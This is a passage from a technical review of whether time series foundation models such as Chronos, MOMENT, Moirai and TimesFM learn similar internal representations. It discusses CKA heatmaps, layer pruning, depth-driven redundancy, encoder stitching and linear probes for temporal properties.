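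The block structure of the large Moirai and Chronos models cannot be predicted from their smaller versions. The small and base versions of Moirai look much alike, with one or two unusual layers at the end, and neither has the two-block structure of the large version.

Wiliński and colleagues also compared different sizes of the same family. These are the paper's only comparisons between separately trained networks. Early layers were similar across sizes and later layers less so, most clearly in Chronos. Without an untrained control, it is hard to tell how much of the early similarity comes from training, since both networks have just received the same tokens. In Chronos, some of it may come from both networks having learned the order of the bins. The lower similarity in later layers is also ambiguous, because CKA gives little weight to any weaker features they share.

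The choice of test series can change all of these scores, and the paper does not state which series it used for the heatmaps. Its separate probing and steering experiments used artificial constants, trends and sine waves. If the heatmaps used series that simple, they would show only how the layers treat a few patterns, and real data might produce different blocks.

### Why similar heatmaps do not imply similar features

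Whether different families learn similar features matters most here, but the paper addresses this only indirectly. It places the heatmaps of the three large models side by side and observes that all have blocks. Neither the main text nor the appendices report CKA between layers of models from different families. The abstract describes the comparison as "within and across different model sizes". The guide to the accompanying code, *Representations in Time Series Foundation Models*, lists a script for similarity maps between layers but mentions no comparison between families. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) likewise has separate heatmaps for Chronos and MOMENT.

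Two models can have identical heatmaps even when their corresponding layers have nothing in common. For the four series in the earlier example, with trend $t$ and seasonality $s$, one network could encode only $t$ in its first two layers and only $s$ in its third, while another encodes only $s$ in its first two and only $t$ in its third. Both heatmaps would show a block of two similar layers followed by an unrelated third, but the CKA between corresponding layers of the two networks would be 0.

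The problem is general. Suppose someone relabels all of MOMENT's activations, so that the office building's vectors now belong to a shop's sales, the shop's to a river's flow, and so on, with the same relabeling at every layer. If $P$ is the matrix that reorders the rows, and $X_i$ and $X_j$ hold the activations at two layers, then

$$(PX_i)^{\top}(PX_j) = X_i^{\top}P^{\top}P X_j = X_i^{\top}X_j$$

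and every cell of the heatmap stays exactly the same. A heatmap of one model therefore contains no information about which series produced which activations. A comparison between models depends entirely on that information. After the relabeling, the CKA between MOMENT and Chronos would fall to about the level of chance.

Two models can also have different heatmaps even though they learn similar features. One might compute the period of a cycle in layer 3 and the other in layer 15. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other would show a close match.

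### Pruning the similar layers

Layers can be similar without being redundant. Suppose a layer receives $(t, s)$ and adds a new feature, $0.5\,ts$, as a third coordinate. The new feature is half as strong as the existing ones, and the CKA between the layer's input and output is still 0.985. If a later layer relies on this feature, removing the layer that adds it will damage the forecast.

Wiliński and colleagues tested for redundancy by keeping the first and last layer of each block and setting the weights of the layers between them to zero, so that the residual stream passes through those middle layers unchanged. They tested MOMENT on filling in missing values and Chronos on forecasting, at first without further training. The table counts the datasets on which this pruning raised or lowered error, measured as mean absolute error for MOMENT and mean absolute scaled error (error relative to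 that of a simple baseline forecast) for Chronos.

| Model | Layers removed | Error rose | Error fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-Large, 9 datasets | 2–4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| | 10–17 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| | 20–22 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| | All 14 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Chronos-Large, 27 datasets | 2–3 | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| | 6–8 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| | 11–12 | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| | 16–21 | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| | All 13 | 22 | 5 | 0 |

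Some of the similar layers are dispensable. Chronos forecast more accurately on two thirds of the datasets without layers 6 to 8. But removing MOMENT's layers 10 to 17, which are inside its largest block, raised the error on all nine datasets and nearly doubled it on electricity consumption, from 0.372 to 0.716. This may be partly because the cut removes eight layers, whereas the cuts to MOMENT's other two blocks remove three each.

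Pruning every block raised MOMENT's error by 19 to 95 percent, depending on the dataset. Chronos's error doubled on electricity demand in Texas and rose by 82 percent on demand in Australia, but it fell on five datasets: exchange rates, car-part sales and three collections of yearly series. Yearly series have no seasonal cycle within the year, so the pruned layers may have mainly helped Chronos model seasonality, though the paper does not test this.

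Fine-tuning offsets most of the damage from pruning. After Wiliński and colleagues trained the fully pruned MOMENT on each target dataset, its squared error was within about 3 percent of the full model's on five of six forecasting datasets and 9 percent lower on the sixth, which tracks influenza-like illness. Without fine-tuning, the pruned model's average classification accuracy was 78.1 percent, compared with 79.4 percent for the original. Anomaly detection suffered far more, with the average F1 score falling by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. How redundant a layer appears therefore depends on the task and on whether the remaining layers are fine-tuned after pruning.

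Pruning all the blocks cut MOMENT's estimated size from 1,302 to 616 megabytes but made it only 5 percent faster. Chronos also became about 5 percent faster, but its size fell by just 23 percent because the cuts affected only its encoder.

### Redundancy as a by-product of depth

If Chronos, MOMENT and Moirai all contain runs of similar layers, this redundancy might itself be something forecasting models learn in common. The broadest evidence on this comes from *The Few Govern the Many* (2025), in which Qiu, Tong and colleagues built eight models, four by adapting language models (GPT-2 and Qwen-3) to time series and four by training decoders from scratch. The models had 6 to 28 layers and up to 1.7 billion trainable parameters. Larger models were often no more accurate than smaller ones. For the decoders trained on single datasets, average squared error rose from 0.229 in the 12-layer version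 to 0.254 in the largest.

To find out why, Qiu and colleagues compared the vectors entering and leaving each layer, using cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. In all eight models, a few layers changed the vectors substantially and most changed them little. They then ranked the layers by an importance score,

$$I^{(\ell)} = \big(1 - R^{(\ell)}\big)\big(1 - \bar{s}^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $R^{(\ell)}$ is a weighted average of the cosine similarity between layer $\ell$'s output and the outputs of preceding layers, and $\bar{s}^{(\ell)}$ is the average similarity between the attention patterns of the layer's heads. A layer scores highly if it both changes the residual stream and has heads that attend to different things. The method sets the score to zero for layers with the smallest Euclidean change, always keeps the first and last layers, and fine-tunes what remains.

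Qiu and colleagues also pruned published models this way, including Sundial, a decoder trained on about a trillion observations. They removed 73 percent of the layers from Sundial, 71 percent from Chronos-Base, 67 percent from Moirai-Large and 81 percent from TimesFM. After both versions were fine-tuned on the target dataset, the pruned version had lower error than the full one in 42 of 44 comparisons. Without fine-tuning, the pruned Sundial's squared error was 18 percent higher on a dataset of electrical transformer temperatures and 35 percent higher on electricity consumption.

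So four quite different forecasting models can lose most of their layers and recover. This is a genuine similarity between them, but depth alone could produce much of it. Suppose each layer of a network adds one new feature to the residual stream, and all the features are equally strong and uncorrelated. The CKA between layers $\ell$ and $m$, with $\ell < m$, is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(\ell, m) = \sqrt{\ell/m}$$

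Layers 1 and 2 have a similarity score of 0.71, while layers 23 and 24 score 0.98, even though all layers contribute equally. If the features take only the values +1 and −1, the cosine similarity between the layers' vectors follows the same formula. Late layers look alike only because each one adds to a sum that is already large.

Qiu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that depth explains the redundancy. The models adapted from GPT-2 and Qwen-3 were as redundant as the decoders trained from scratch, even though adaptation had changed only their positional encodings and normalization layers. Their other weights came from training on text, so the redundancy is unlikely to be specific to time series. Depth also affected the attention heads. In models with 6 or 12 layers, the heads in the early layers attended to different things, while in the 28-layer models the heads were similar in almost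 every layer.

A control with randomly chosen layers weakens the claim that particular layers are special. In three published forecasters based on GPT-2, Qiu and colleagues kept as many layers as in the selected set but chose them at random. Squared error was 2 to 5 percent higher than with the selected layers, and in two of the three models it was lower than with the full network. Most of the benefit apparently came from having a smaller network, whichever layers it contained. The control did not cover Sundial, Chronos, Moirai or TimesFM.

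Depth does not explain everything in the heatmaps. The formula above gives a smooth gradient, but MOMENT-Large has a visible boundary between layers 18 and 19, which suggests that something changes there. Other models have boundaries in different places. Chronos-Large has one between layers 4 and 5 and another between layers 9 and 10, and Moirai-Large has a single boundary about a third of the way through. The models share roughly the pattern that any deep residual network would have, but differ in the details that might reflect learning.

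The layers may still be redundant because forecasting requires few steps of computation. Even then, two models could each need only six layers and use them to compute different things.

### Direct comparisons between families

The closest thing to a direct test on time series uses brain recordings. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 foundation models for electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. The models came from five families with different architectures, training data and objectives. All processed recordings of six people watching the same three hours of a television comedy. The researchers averaged the activations over the six viewers and converted them to 1,080 shared ten-second windows. They then computed linear CKA and mutual nearest neighbors for each pair of models and reported the best score over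 all pairs of layers.

Neighboring windows of a recording resemble each other, so two models could appear similar just because their activations both drift slowly. To control for this, Waehner and colleagues shifted one model's sequence of windows relative to the other's, wrapping the end around to the beginning. The shift breaks the match between the models' windows but preserves the drift within each sequence.

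All 78 pairs of models from different families exceeded this baseline on nearest neighbors, and 75 did on CKA. This is good evidence that independently developed time series models can represent the same inputs in related ways. The similarity may still be small, since even a small excess over the baseline can be statistically significant.

The result also does not show that the similarity was learned, because Waehner and colleagues did not report scores for untrained versions of the models. They found that the better a linear predictor could recover simple properties of the signal from a model, such as the power in each frequency band, the more similar that model was to other families. This could be because better models converge, or because these models preserve more of their common input. EEG models also perform a different task from forecasting models, so the result may not apply to forecasting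 models.

Most pairs of forecasting models don't divide their input into the same units, which makes them harder to compare than language models that share a tokenizer. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compares transformers with state-space models, a recurrent alternative, on 10,000 tokens of web text. All the models use the same tokenizer, so each token has a vector in every model. The overlap between nearest neighbors was high at corresponding depths, even though the architectures differ.

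TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 are an exception because researchers could compare them patch by patch. Both are decoders with patches of 32 values, so, apart from how they normalize the input, the activation for the tenth patch in each model depends on the same 320 values. Their training data also has limited overlap, but a high similarity score might reflect their shared design features.

The original Chronos and Toto 1.0 differ more in design, but they cut series into pieces of different lengths. The simplest way to compare them is to use one vector for each window. *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) extracts such vectors from Chronos-2, MOMENT and TOTEM. TOTEM converts series into discrete codes, so the method already works across different input formats. Wiliński and colleagues could also have used it to compare MOMENT-Large with Chronos-Large. Each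 has 24 encoder layers, so the comparison would yield 576 scores, one for each pair of layers.

For either pair, the test series should be ones that neither model trained on, such as measurements recorded after both were released. The series should vary in trend, period and noise, and untrained versions of both models should process the same windows, with the same search over layers. The developers have published the weights, so none of this requires new training or access to private data. Kucukahmetler and colleagues have exchanged encoders and decoders between different kinds of forecaster, but they used small networks that they trained themselves, with decoders built to read relative representations.

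## Experiments that vary only the seed, the architecture or the data

Published forecasting models differ in so many ways that a similarity between two of them is hard to explain. Researchers who train their own networks can vary one factor and hold most others fixed. Kucukahmetler and colleagues varied the seed this way and, with less strict control, the architecture, using networks much smaller than any foundation model. Nobody appears to have done the same for training data, although suitable foundation models exist.

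### Small networks trained on one system each

Kucukahmetler and colleagues trained 11 kinds of network to forecast seven dynamical systems, in which a fixed rule determines how each state leads to the next. One is Lorenz-63, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

$$\dot{x} = 10(y-x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Lorenz-63, the double pendulum, the logistic map and "random skew" (in which one chaotic system weakly drives another) are chaotic, so two paths that start almost together soon diverge. The limit cycle and the Hopf oscillator settle into a regular loop. The seventh system uses three numbers to describe the wake of a fluid flowing past a cylinder.

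In most of the networks, an encoder turns a window of past states into one vector, and a decoder turns that vector into a forecast of the next 50 states. There are three families and one outlier:

- Perceptrons process the whole window in one pass.
- Recurrent networks read it one state at a time and keep a running memory.
- Transformers use attention.
- The echo-state network is a recurrent network whose internal weights stay random. Training fits only a linear layer that reads the forecast from its internal state.

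Each family has two variants that move the vector forward in time before decoding it. The Koopman variant multiplies it by the same learned matrix at every step, and the neural ODE variant applies a learned differential equation. The recurrent family also has an autoregressive version.

Kucukahmetler and colleagues trained each network on ten paths of 500 steps from a single system, and repeated the training with five seeds. They also tuned settings such as width and learning rate separately for each kind of network, so differences between kinds may not come from architecture alone.

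### Alignment with the observed data

To compare encoders, Kucukahmetler and colleagues computed relative representations, which describe each input by its similarities to a shared set of anchors (80 in this case). Their tables report each network's alignment with the "true system", a phrase that is easy to misread. The comparison is with the relative representation of the observed trajectories:

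$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(r_{\text{network}}(x_i),\; r_{\text{observed}}(x_i)\big)$$

An encoder that output the observed states unchanged would score 1. Kucukahmetler and colleagues stress that a high score does not mean a network has recovered the equations behind the data. The table gives the results for Lorenz-63, averaged over the five seeds.

| Network | Squared forecast error | Alignment |
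|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.3828 | 0.71 |
| Koopman perceptron | 0.3597 | 0.64 |
| Neural ODE perceptron | 0.3684 | 0.75 |
| Recurrent | 0.0096 | 0.91 |
| Autoregressive recurrent | 0.0422 | 0.91 |
| Koopman recurrent | 0.1259 | 0.89 |
| Neural ODE recurrent | 0.1576 | 0.91 |
| Transformer | 0.0049 | 0.73 |
| Koopman transformer | 0.0129 | 0.74 |
| Neural ODE transformer | 0.0244 | 0.64 |
| Echo-state | 0.0102 | 0.34 |

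More accurate models do not always have higher alignment. The transformer has about half the recurrent network's error but much lower alignment. The perceptron's alignment is almost the same as the transformer's, but its error is 78 times as large. The echo-state network forecasts about as well as the recurrent network, but its alignment is only 0.34. Across many settings and systems, however, Kucukahmetler and colleagues found that better forecasters tend to align more closely with the data, though the strength of the relationship varied by model family and system.

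Networks with low alignment can still encode the current state. On Lorenz-63, a linear probe recovered the state almost perfectly from the original vectors of every family, so the networks encode the same readable information in different geometries.

The other systems give a more complicated picture. This table shows alignment for the basic version of each family and for the echo-state network.

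| System | Perceptron | Recurrent | Transformer | Echo-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Double pendulum | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Random skew | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Limit cycle | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Cylinder wake | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hopf oscillator | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Logistic map | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

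The echo-state network's alignment exceeds 0.9 on five of the seven systems and is the highest of all 11 networks on random skew and the Hopf oscillator. Since its internal weights are random, high alignment is not evidence of learning. The training curves support this, since on every system except the logistic map, the recurrent networks started training with fairly high alignment and kept it while their error fell. Perceptrons also started with high alignment on most systems, but on Lorenz-63 and the double pendulum their alignment rose as they learned.

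A network can align well and still forecast badly. On the logistic map, the neural ODE perceptron had an alignment of 0.92 and an error of 0.90. Because Kucukahmetler and colleagues standardized the data, always forecasting the mean would give an error of about 1. The logistic map has only one variable, and the cosine between two centered numbers is either 1 or −1. So the observed data's relative representation probably contains little more than whether each state is above or below average, and an encoder can match that without capturing much else about the state.

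### Similarity within and between families

Kucukahmetler and colleagues also compared the networks with one another. The three perceptrons clustered together on every system, and the recurrent networks did so on all but the logistic map. Transformers tended to align less with the other families, most clearly on Lorenz-63, the double pendulum and random skew. A preliminary test on recordings from electrodes inside one person's skull showed a similar pattern.

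Some of this clustering follows automatically from alignment with the data. If two networks have alignments $a$ and $b$ with the observed trajectories, the average cosine between their own relative representations must be at least

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

Two recurrent networks that each have a similarity of 0.91 to the input on Lorenz-63 must therefore have a similarity of at least 0.66 to each other. On the limit cycle, a recurrent network and a transformer must have a similarity of at least 0.95. The networks can reach both minimums without having anything in common beyond their resemblance to the input.

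The perceptrons' alignments with the input are about 0.71 on Lorenz-63, low enough that two perceptrons could have a similarity of almost 0 to each other. They cluster anyway, which suggests that they depart from the input in the same way. It is hard to say how strongly they cluster, because the paper shows similarities between networks only as heatmaps. The heatmaps also leave out untrained networks, so the shared departure could come from the perceptron's architecture rather than from training.

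*Analyzing Deep Transformer Models for Time Series Forecasting via Manifold Learning* (Kaufman and Azencot, 2024) offers some evidence that training itself makes forecasters more alike. The untrained models had different geometric structures, which converged rapidly during training. But two networks can arrange their activations in similar shapes without placing the same inputs in corresponding positions.

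### How much the seed matters

The effect of the seed also depends on the architecture. On Lorenz-63, the standard deviation of alignment across seeds was 0.01 for the recurrent network, 0.05 for the transformer and 0.12 for the neural ODE transformer. On the double pendulum, the transformer's alignment averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while its error was 0.0072 with a standard deviation of 0.0010. These transformers forecast almost equally well, but they cannot all have the same geometry because their alignments differ.

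Recurrent networks can be less stable than transformers. On the logistic map, their alignment had a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.002 for the transformer.

These figures still don't measure the similarity between models trained from different seeds. Two transformers could both have an alignment of 0.73 with the data while differing greatly from each other. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found correlations above 0.99 between the layer-to-layer heatmaps of language models trained from different seeds, but networks with matching heatmaps can still have different features.

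### Noise, window length and controls

Adding noise to the input reduced accuracy and alignment at different rates. Recurrent networks tended to lose alignment faster than accuracy. Transformers' accuracy fell steeply on Lorenz-63 and the double pendulum. Longer input windows made perceptrons less accurate and less aligned on five of the seven systems. Window length had little effect on the accuracy of transformers and recurrent networks, but it made their alignment much more variable on some systems. A similarity score for two forecasters therefore applies only to the noise level and window length of the test.

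Kucukahmetler and colleagues checked that their alignment score is not high by chance. For a perceptron on Lorenz-63, alignment was about 0.74 when the network and the observed data shared the same anchors, and about 0 when they had different ones. With shared anchors, the average barely changed once there were at least 16. Like shuffling the inputs, this control rules out chance agreement but not similarity that comes from the architecture or the input.

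The pattern also holds without relative representations. Similarity between the original vectors of networks from three seeds was strong within the perceptron and recurrent families and weaker for transformers and the echo-state network, whether measured by CKA, Procrustes distance or representational similarity analysis.

### Swapping encoders and decoders

Stitching one network's encoder to another's decoder normally requires a fitted map. Kucukahmetler and colleagues avoided this by training networks whose decoders took relative representations with 32 anchors as input, so any encoder could feed any decoder directly. For comparison, they also swapped parts between networks trained on ordinary vectors. They left out the recurrent and echo-state networks because those decoders need a hidden state that the other encoders do not provide.

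The table gives some of the average squared errors on Lorenz-63.

| Encoder | Decoder | Original vectors | Relative representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Perceptron | 1.655 | 0.383 |
| Transformer | Transformer | 0.265 | 0.043 |
| Perceptron | Transformer | 0.293 | 0.825 |
| Transformer | Perceptron | 1.538 | 2.019 |
| Transformer | Neural ODE perceptron | 2.389 | 1.754 |
| Perceptron | Koopman perceptron | 2.459 | 2.818 |
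| Transformer | Koopman perceptron | 2.118 | 9.517 |

Within families, relative representations helped in 17 of 18 combinations. The exception was a perceptron encoder with a Koopman perceptron decoder. Stitched perceptrons had an error of 0.383, which matches that of an intact perceptron trained on ordinary vectors. The error for stitched transformers fell from 0.265 to 0.043, but this is still almost nine times the intact transformer's error. Some of that gap may come from compressing the encoder's output into 32 similarities rather than from the swap.

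Between families, relative representations helped in only 7 of 18 combinations. Transformer encoders did especially badly with perceptron decoders. All nine of these combinations had errors above 1.5 with either kind of representation, which is worse than always forecasting the mean. A pair whose error rose from 1.538 to 2.019 was therefore already incompatible before the increase.

The reverse combination appears more successful. A transformer decoder had an error of 0.293 with a perceptron's unadapted vectors. Kucukahmetler and colleagues describe transformer decoders as strong universal decoders. But the decoder did about as well with vectors from any of the six encoders, with errors between 0.184 and 0.293, and one of the perceptron encoders gave a lower error than another transformer did. If the decoder relied heavily on the encoder's coordinates, unrelated coordinates should have raised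 the error more. Perhaps it makes little use of the encoder's vector, in which case the low error is weak evidence of similarity. Feeding the decoder random vectors would test this.

In the stitching experiments, networks of the same family could usually exchange parts if they trained with a shared coordinate system, but a perceptron decoder could not use a transformer encoder's output even then. The encoder's output probably contains the necessary information, since a linear probe can recover the current state from either kind of encoder. A fitted map might therefore connect the two families even though a fixed set of anchors does not.

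### From small networks to foundation models

None of these networks is a foundation model. A network trained only on Lorenz-63 has to represent where the system is on its path, but it doesn't have to identify the kind of series because that never changes. Chronos has to infer the kind of series from each new window. Features such as the strength of a trend or the length of a cycle may only become useful when a model handles many kinds of series.

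The family clusters are also a poor guide to published models, nearly all of which are transformers. The three transformers in the experiment have the same basic encoder and decoder and were trained on the same data. Chronos and TimesFM differ much more, in their patches, objectives and training data.

The foundation models best suited to a controlled comparison were trained for an experiment on accuracy. In *Mix, Don't Pick*, Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of Chronos and Moirai from scratch on 16 collections of data, each with a million windows of 1,024 values. One collection contained only real series, 11 each came from a different synthetic generator, one mixed all the generators equally, and three combined that mixture with real data. For the comparison of real and synthetic data, they trained each model with three seeds. The table shows the error of the models'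 probabilistic forecasts on GIFT-Eval and its standard deviation across seeds. An error of 1 matches that of a forecast that repeats the last season.

| Training data | Moirai-Small | Chronos-T5-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| All real | 0.830 ± 0.014 | 0.779 ± 0.010 |
| 75% real | 0.685 ± 0.015 | 0.794 ± 0.011 |
| 50% real | 0.710 ± 0.015 | 0.772 ± 0.016 |
| 25% real | 0.775 ± 0.012 | 0.780 ± 0.010 |
| All synthetic | 0.733 ± 0.014 | 0.899 ± 0.015 |

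Changing the seed altered the error by only 1 or 2 percent. Replacing all the real data with synthetic data made Moirai about 12 percent more accurate and Chronos about 15 percent less accurate. Among the 11 generators of synthetic data, exponential smoothing produced the second-best training data for Moirai and the worst for Chronos, and the rank correlation between the two models' orderings of the generators was only 0.23. The effect of training data on accuracy therefore depends on the architecture, and its effect on internal features may too.

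Nagpal and colleagues report only forecast errors, which cannot show whether the networks learned similar internal features. The double-pendulum transformers had similar errors across seeds, but their internal geometry varied widely, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that networks share features.

### Has anyone isolated the effect of training data?

There seems to be no published comparison of activations between forecasting foundation models that differ only in their seed or only in their training data. The closest evidence comes from the study of encoders for long-running records, which are not general forecasting models. In that study, changing the training period lowered CKA far more than changing the seed did.

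Two versions of Chronos-2 are promising candidates for comparison. Ansari and colleagues trained one only on real series and the other only on synthetic ones, with the same architecture and shortened training schedule. On GIFT-Eval, their errors were respectively 48.4 and 49.1 percent below that of a forecast that repeats the last season. The two versions share no training series, so any similarity between them would have to come from their common design or from structure that real and synthetic series share. However, the real data contained only single series, while the synthetic data included groups of related ones, so only the version trained on synthetic data could learn how one series affects another.

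AutoGluon's publicly available *Chronos-2-Synth* was trained only on synthetic data. The obvious model to compare it with is the standard Chronos-2, but that was trained on both real and synthetic series, so any similarity between the two could come from the synthetic data they share. The documentation for Chronos-2-Synth also does not state whether its seed and training schedule match those of the standard model.

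Accuracy on particular kinds of data gives indirect evidence that the training corpus matters. Wikipedia page views dominate TimesFM's training data, and *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested whether this gives it an advantage on page views recorded after its training data ends. Among six pretrained models, those in the TimesFM family ranked on average 0.53 places better than those in the Chronos family on Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places better on series from four other fields. The effect is modest, and the paper presents overlap with the training data as a possible explanation, since the two families also differ in architecture and objective. Even a confirmed advantage would not show that TimesFM has features for page views that Chronos lacks, because TimesFM might use the same features more accurately.

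Researchers have already built much of what a comparison of architectures would need. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) pretrained forecasting models with different architectures on the same 47.5 million series, at five sizes from 1 million to 80 million parameters. At each size, the models had the same width and depth. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) randomly initialized seven published models, including three sizes of MOMENT, five times each. It used them to measure how much pretraining improves classification, but they could also serve as untrained controls that show how much similarity exists before training.

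The comparison of real and synthetic data by Nagpal and colleagues would be the best place to begin, since its 30 networks cover every combination of two architectures, five collections of data and three seeds. They include 30 pairs that differ only in seed, 180 that share an architecture but trained on different data, and 45 that share their data but differ in architecture. The code is public, and retraining the networks should be affordable, as Ansari and colleagues put the cost of training the original Chronos-T5 Mini at $252. If networks trained on different data proved as similar as networks that differ only in seed, the choice of training data would have little effect on overall geometry. Researchers would have to match individual features directly to find out whether the data affects them.

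## Temporal properties that can be read out of many models

Before trying to match individual features, researchers can check whether two models contain the same information at all. The usual tool is a probe, a simple predictor trained to estimate a known property of a series from a model's activations. A linear probe for the slope of a trend computes

$$\hat{z} = w^{\top}h + b$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\hat{z}$ the estimated slope. The forecasting model stays frozen. The researcher fits only $w$ and $b$, using series with known slopes, and then measures how accurate the estimates are on new series.

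If probes for a property work on two models, both models contain it in a simple form. Each model gets its own probe, so the two may still store the property along different directions. In the earlier four-series example, the trend can be recovered perfectly with weights of (1, 0) from Model A and (0.71, 0.71) from Model B, the rotated version of A. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the property, because probing doesn't involve the later layers.

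A failed linear probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect. Model D gives $(10t, ts)$, and no linear probe can estimate seasonality from it, because $s$ is uncorrelated with both coordinates, but their product is exactly $10s$.

### Nine models and thirteen laws

The most detailed comparison is by Yang and colleagues, who probed Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TimesFM-3, Toto 1.0, the small version of Moirai 1.1, Sundial, Time-MoE, TTM and Timer-XL, another decoder. They generated artificial series from thirteen laws, formulas that each produce a family of series from a few parameters. One law is a straight line plus noise. Another is mean reversion, in which a series keeps drifting back toward its average $\mu$:

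$$s_t = \mu + \rho\,(s_{t-1}-\mu) + \eta_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is random noise, and the persistence $\rho$ sets how slowly the series returns. Most of the models received 256 values and forecast the next 16.

The first set of probes had to identify which law produced each series. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1, seven models averaged between 0.94 and 0.97, Moirai 0.91 and TTM 0.76. In seven of the nine models, the probe's most common error on a random walk with drift was to label it a linear trend. This shared error is weak evidence about the models themselves, because a strongly drifting random walk looks much like a noisy line over 256 values, and any classifier would tend to confuse the two.

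A second set of probes estimated the parameters. Noise limits how accurately anyone can do this, so Yang and colleagues divided each probe's correlation with the true value by that of a reference estimate:

$$D = \frac{r_{\text{probe}}}{r_{\text{reference}}}$$

The reference uses the law and details such as the noise level, which the models do not receive. Across 63 combinations of model and parameter, the median readability score was 0.982. Fifteen of the sixteen scores below 0.90 were for two parameters: the frequency of an oscillation and seasonal persistence, which is how strongly a series depends on its value one season earlier. Scores for frequency ranged from 0.49 in TTM to 0.80 in Chronos-2. Scores for seasonal persistence ranged from 0.63 in Moirai to 0.93 in Chronos-2 and both versions of TimesFM.

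The sixteenth low score was TimesFM-3's 0.37 for trend slope, which the other eight models represented almost perfectly. A preprocessing step caused the low score. When a window has a strong linear trend, TimesFM-3 subtracts the fitted line before the transformer layers and adds its continuation back to the finished forecast, so the slope information bypasses the layers the probe examined. This happened in 48 percent of the test series. The probe could not read the slope at any layer in those series, but it scored about 0.99 in the rest. With the step switched off, the overall score rose to more than 0.99.

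### Agreement that the input explains

Yang and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the raw window to see which properties are easy to read from the series itself. They used a slightly different set of series, so the ranges below differ a little from those above.

| Parameter | Readability across the nine models | Probe on the raw window |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of a linear trend | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
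| Rate of saturating growth | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Rate of exponential relaxation | 0.82–0.99 | 0.83–0.84 |
| Persistence in mean reversion | 0.91–0.98 | 0 |
| Decay rate of a damped oscillation | 0.93–1.00 | About 0 |
| Width of a transient pulse | 0.98–0.99 | About 0 |
| Seasonal persistence | 0.65–0.94 | About 0 |
| Frequency of an oscillation | 0.44–0.76 | About 0 |

The result for trend slope is close to trivial. The standard least-squares estimate of a slope is

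$$\hat{S} = \frac{\sum_t (t-c)\,x_t}{\sum_t (t-c)^2}$$

where $c$ is the midpoint of the window. This is just a weighted sum of the values, which is exactly what a linear probe computes. A network only has to preserve its input for the slope to remain readable.

Persistence is different because it depends on how neighboring values vary together:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\mu)(x_{t+1}-\mu)}{\sum_t (x_t-\mu)^2}$$

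A weighted sum of raw values cannot track this quantity, because a mean-reverting series is as likely to be above its average as below it, and the sum therefore has the same expected value whatever the persistence. The models' layers must have computed something like these products, and in all nine models a linear probe could recover at least 90 percent of the reference correlation. The agreement on mean reversion and damped oscillation is therefore more informative than the agreement on trend.

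The evidence for oscillation frequency is less clear. The probe on the raw window fails, but a second input control, which Yang and colleagues label "matched", scores between 0.65 and 0.72, higher than five of the nine models.

Even the agreement on mean reversion may not come from training, since a network with random weights also computes nonlinear functions of its input. Yang and colleagues report no probes of untrained models. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* includes this control for Toto 1.0 and the base version of MOMENT. It uses BOOM, Datadog's public collection of 2,807 series of measurements from computer systems, and probes for four labels: the sampling interval (short or medium); the type of metric; the domain, such as databases or infrastructure; and the number of variables recorded together. The table gives the average F1 score over classes, where 1 is perfect.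 The last column shows the best of four models trained from scratch on Toto's input windows.

| Label | Toto, trained | Toto, random weights | MOMENT, trained | MOMENT, random weights | Best model on raw window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval | 0.766 | 0.547 | 0.632 | 0.556 | 0.633 |
| Metric type | 0.545 | 0.398 | 0.499 | 0.452 | 0.498 |
| Domain | 0.484 | 0.362 | 0.437 | 0.409 | 0.482 |
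| Number of variables | 0.471 | 0.250 | 0.259 | 0.257 | 0.961 |

Training made the first three labels easier to read in both models, in all five random splits of the data. But it raised MOMENT's score for sampling interval by only 0.08, compared with 0.22 for Toto. Much of what a probe finds in MOMENT is there before training. Running Toto's trained layers in a shuffled order gave 0.567 for sampling interval, barely above the score with random weights, so the trained model's higher score depends on the order of its layers.

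The sampling interval and metric type were the only properties for which Toto clearly beat the models trained on the raw window. Those models were trained on just 500 series, so better ones might match Toto. It is also unknown whether Datadog's internal training data for Toto overlaps with BOOM.

In *Aionoscope*, Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero (2026) probed 37 models on artificial mixtures of up to three components, drawn from 14 that included trends, waves, spikes and kinds of noise. They scored how well a probe detects each component by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a series with the component above one without it. The three best-known forecasters scored almost the same, with Chronos-2 at 0.963, TimesFM at 0.961 and Toto at 0.957. But a baseline probe on hand-made statistics and the frequency spectrum scored between 0.90 and 0.93, depending on the length of the series, which means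 that much of this agreement requires little beyond standard signal processing.

The same three models differed much more in how well probes could recover a pattern's exact parameter values. On average, the probes explained 37 percent of the variance in these values for Chronos-2, 38 percent for TimesFM and 55 percent for Toto. Statistics computed over short stretches of the series explained 27 to 53 percent. MantisV2, a 4.2-million-parameter model built for representation learning instead of forecasting, had the best result at 69 percent. These comparisons are rough because each model received windows of the length that suits it.

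### Properties that are hard to read

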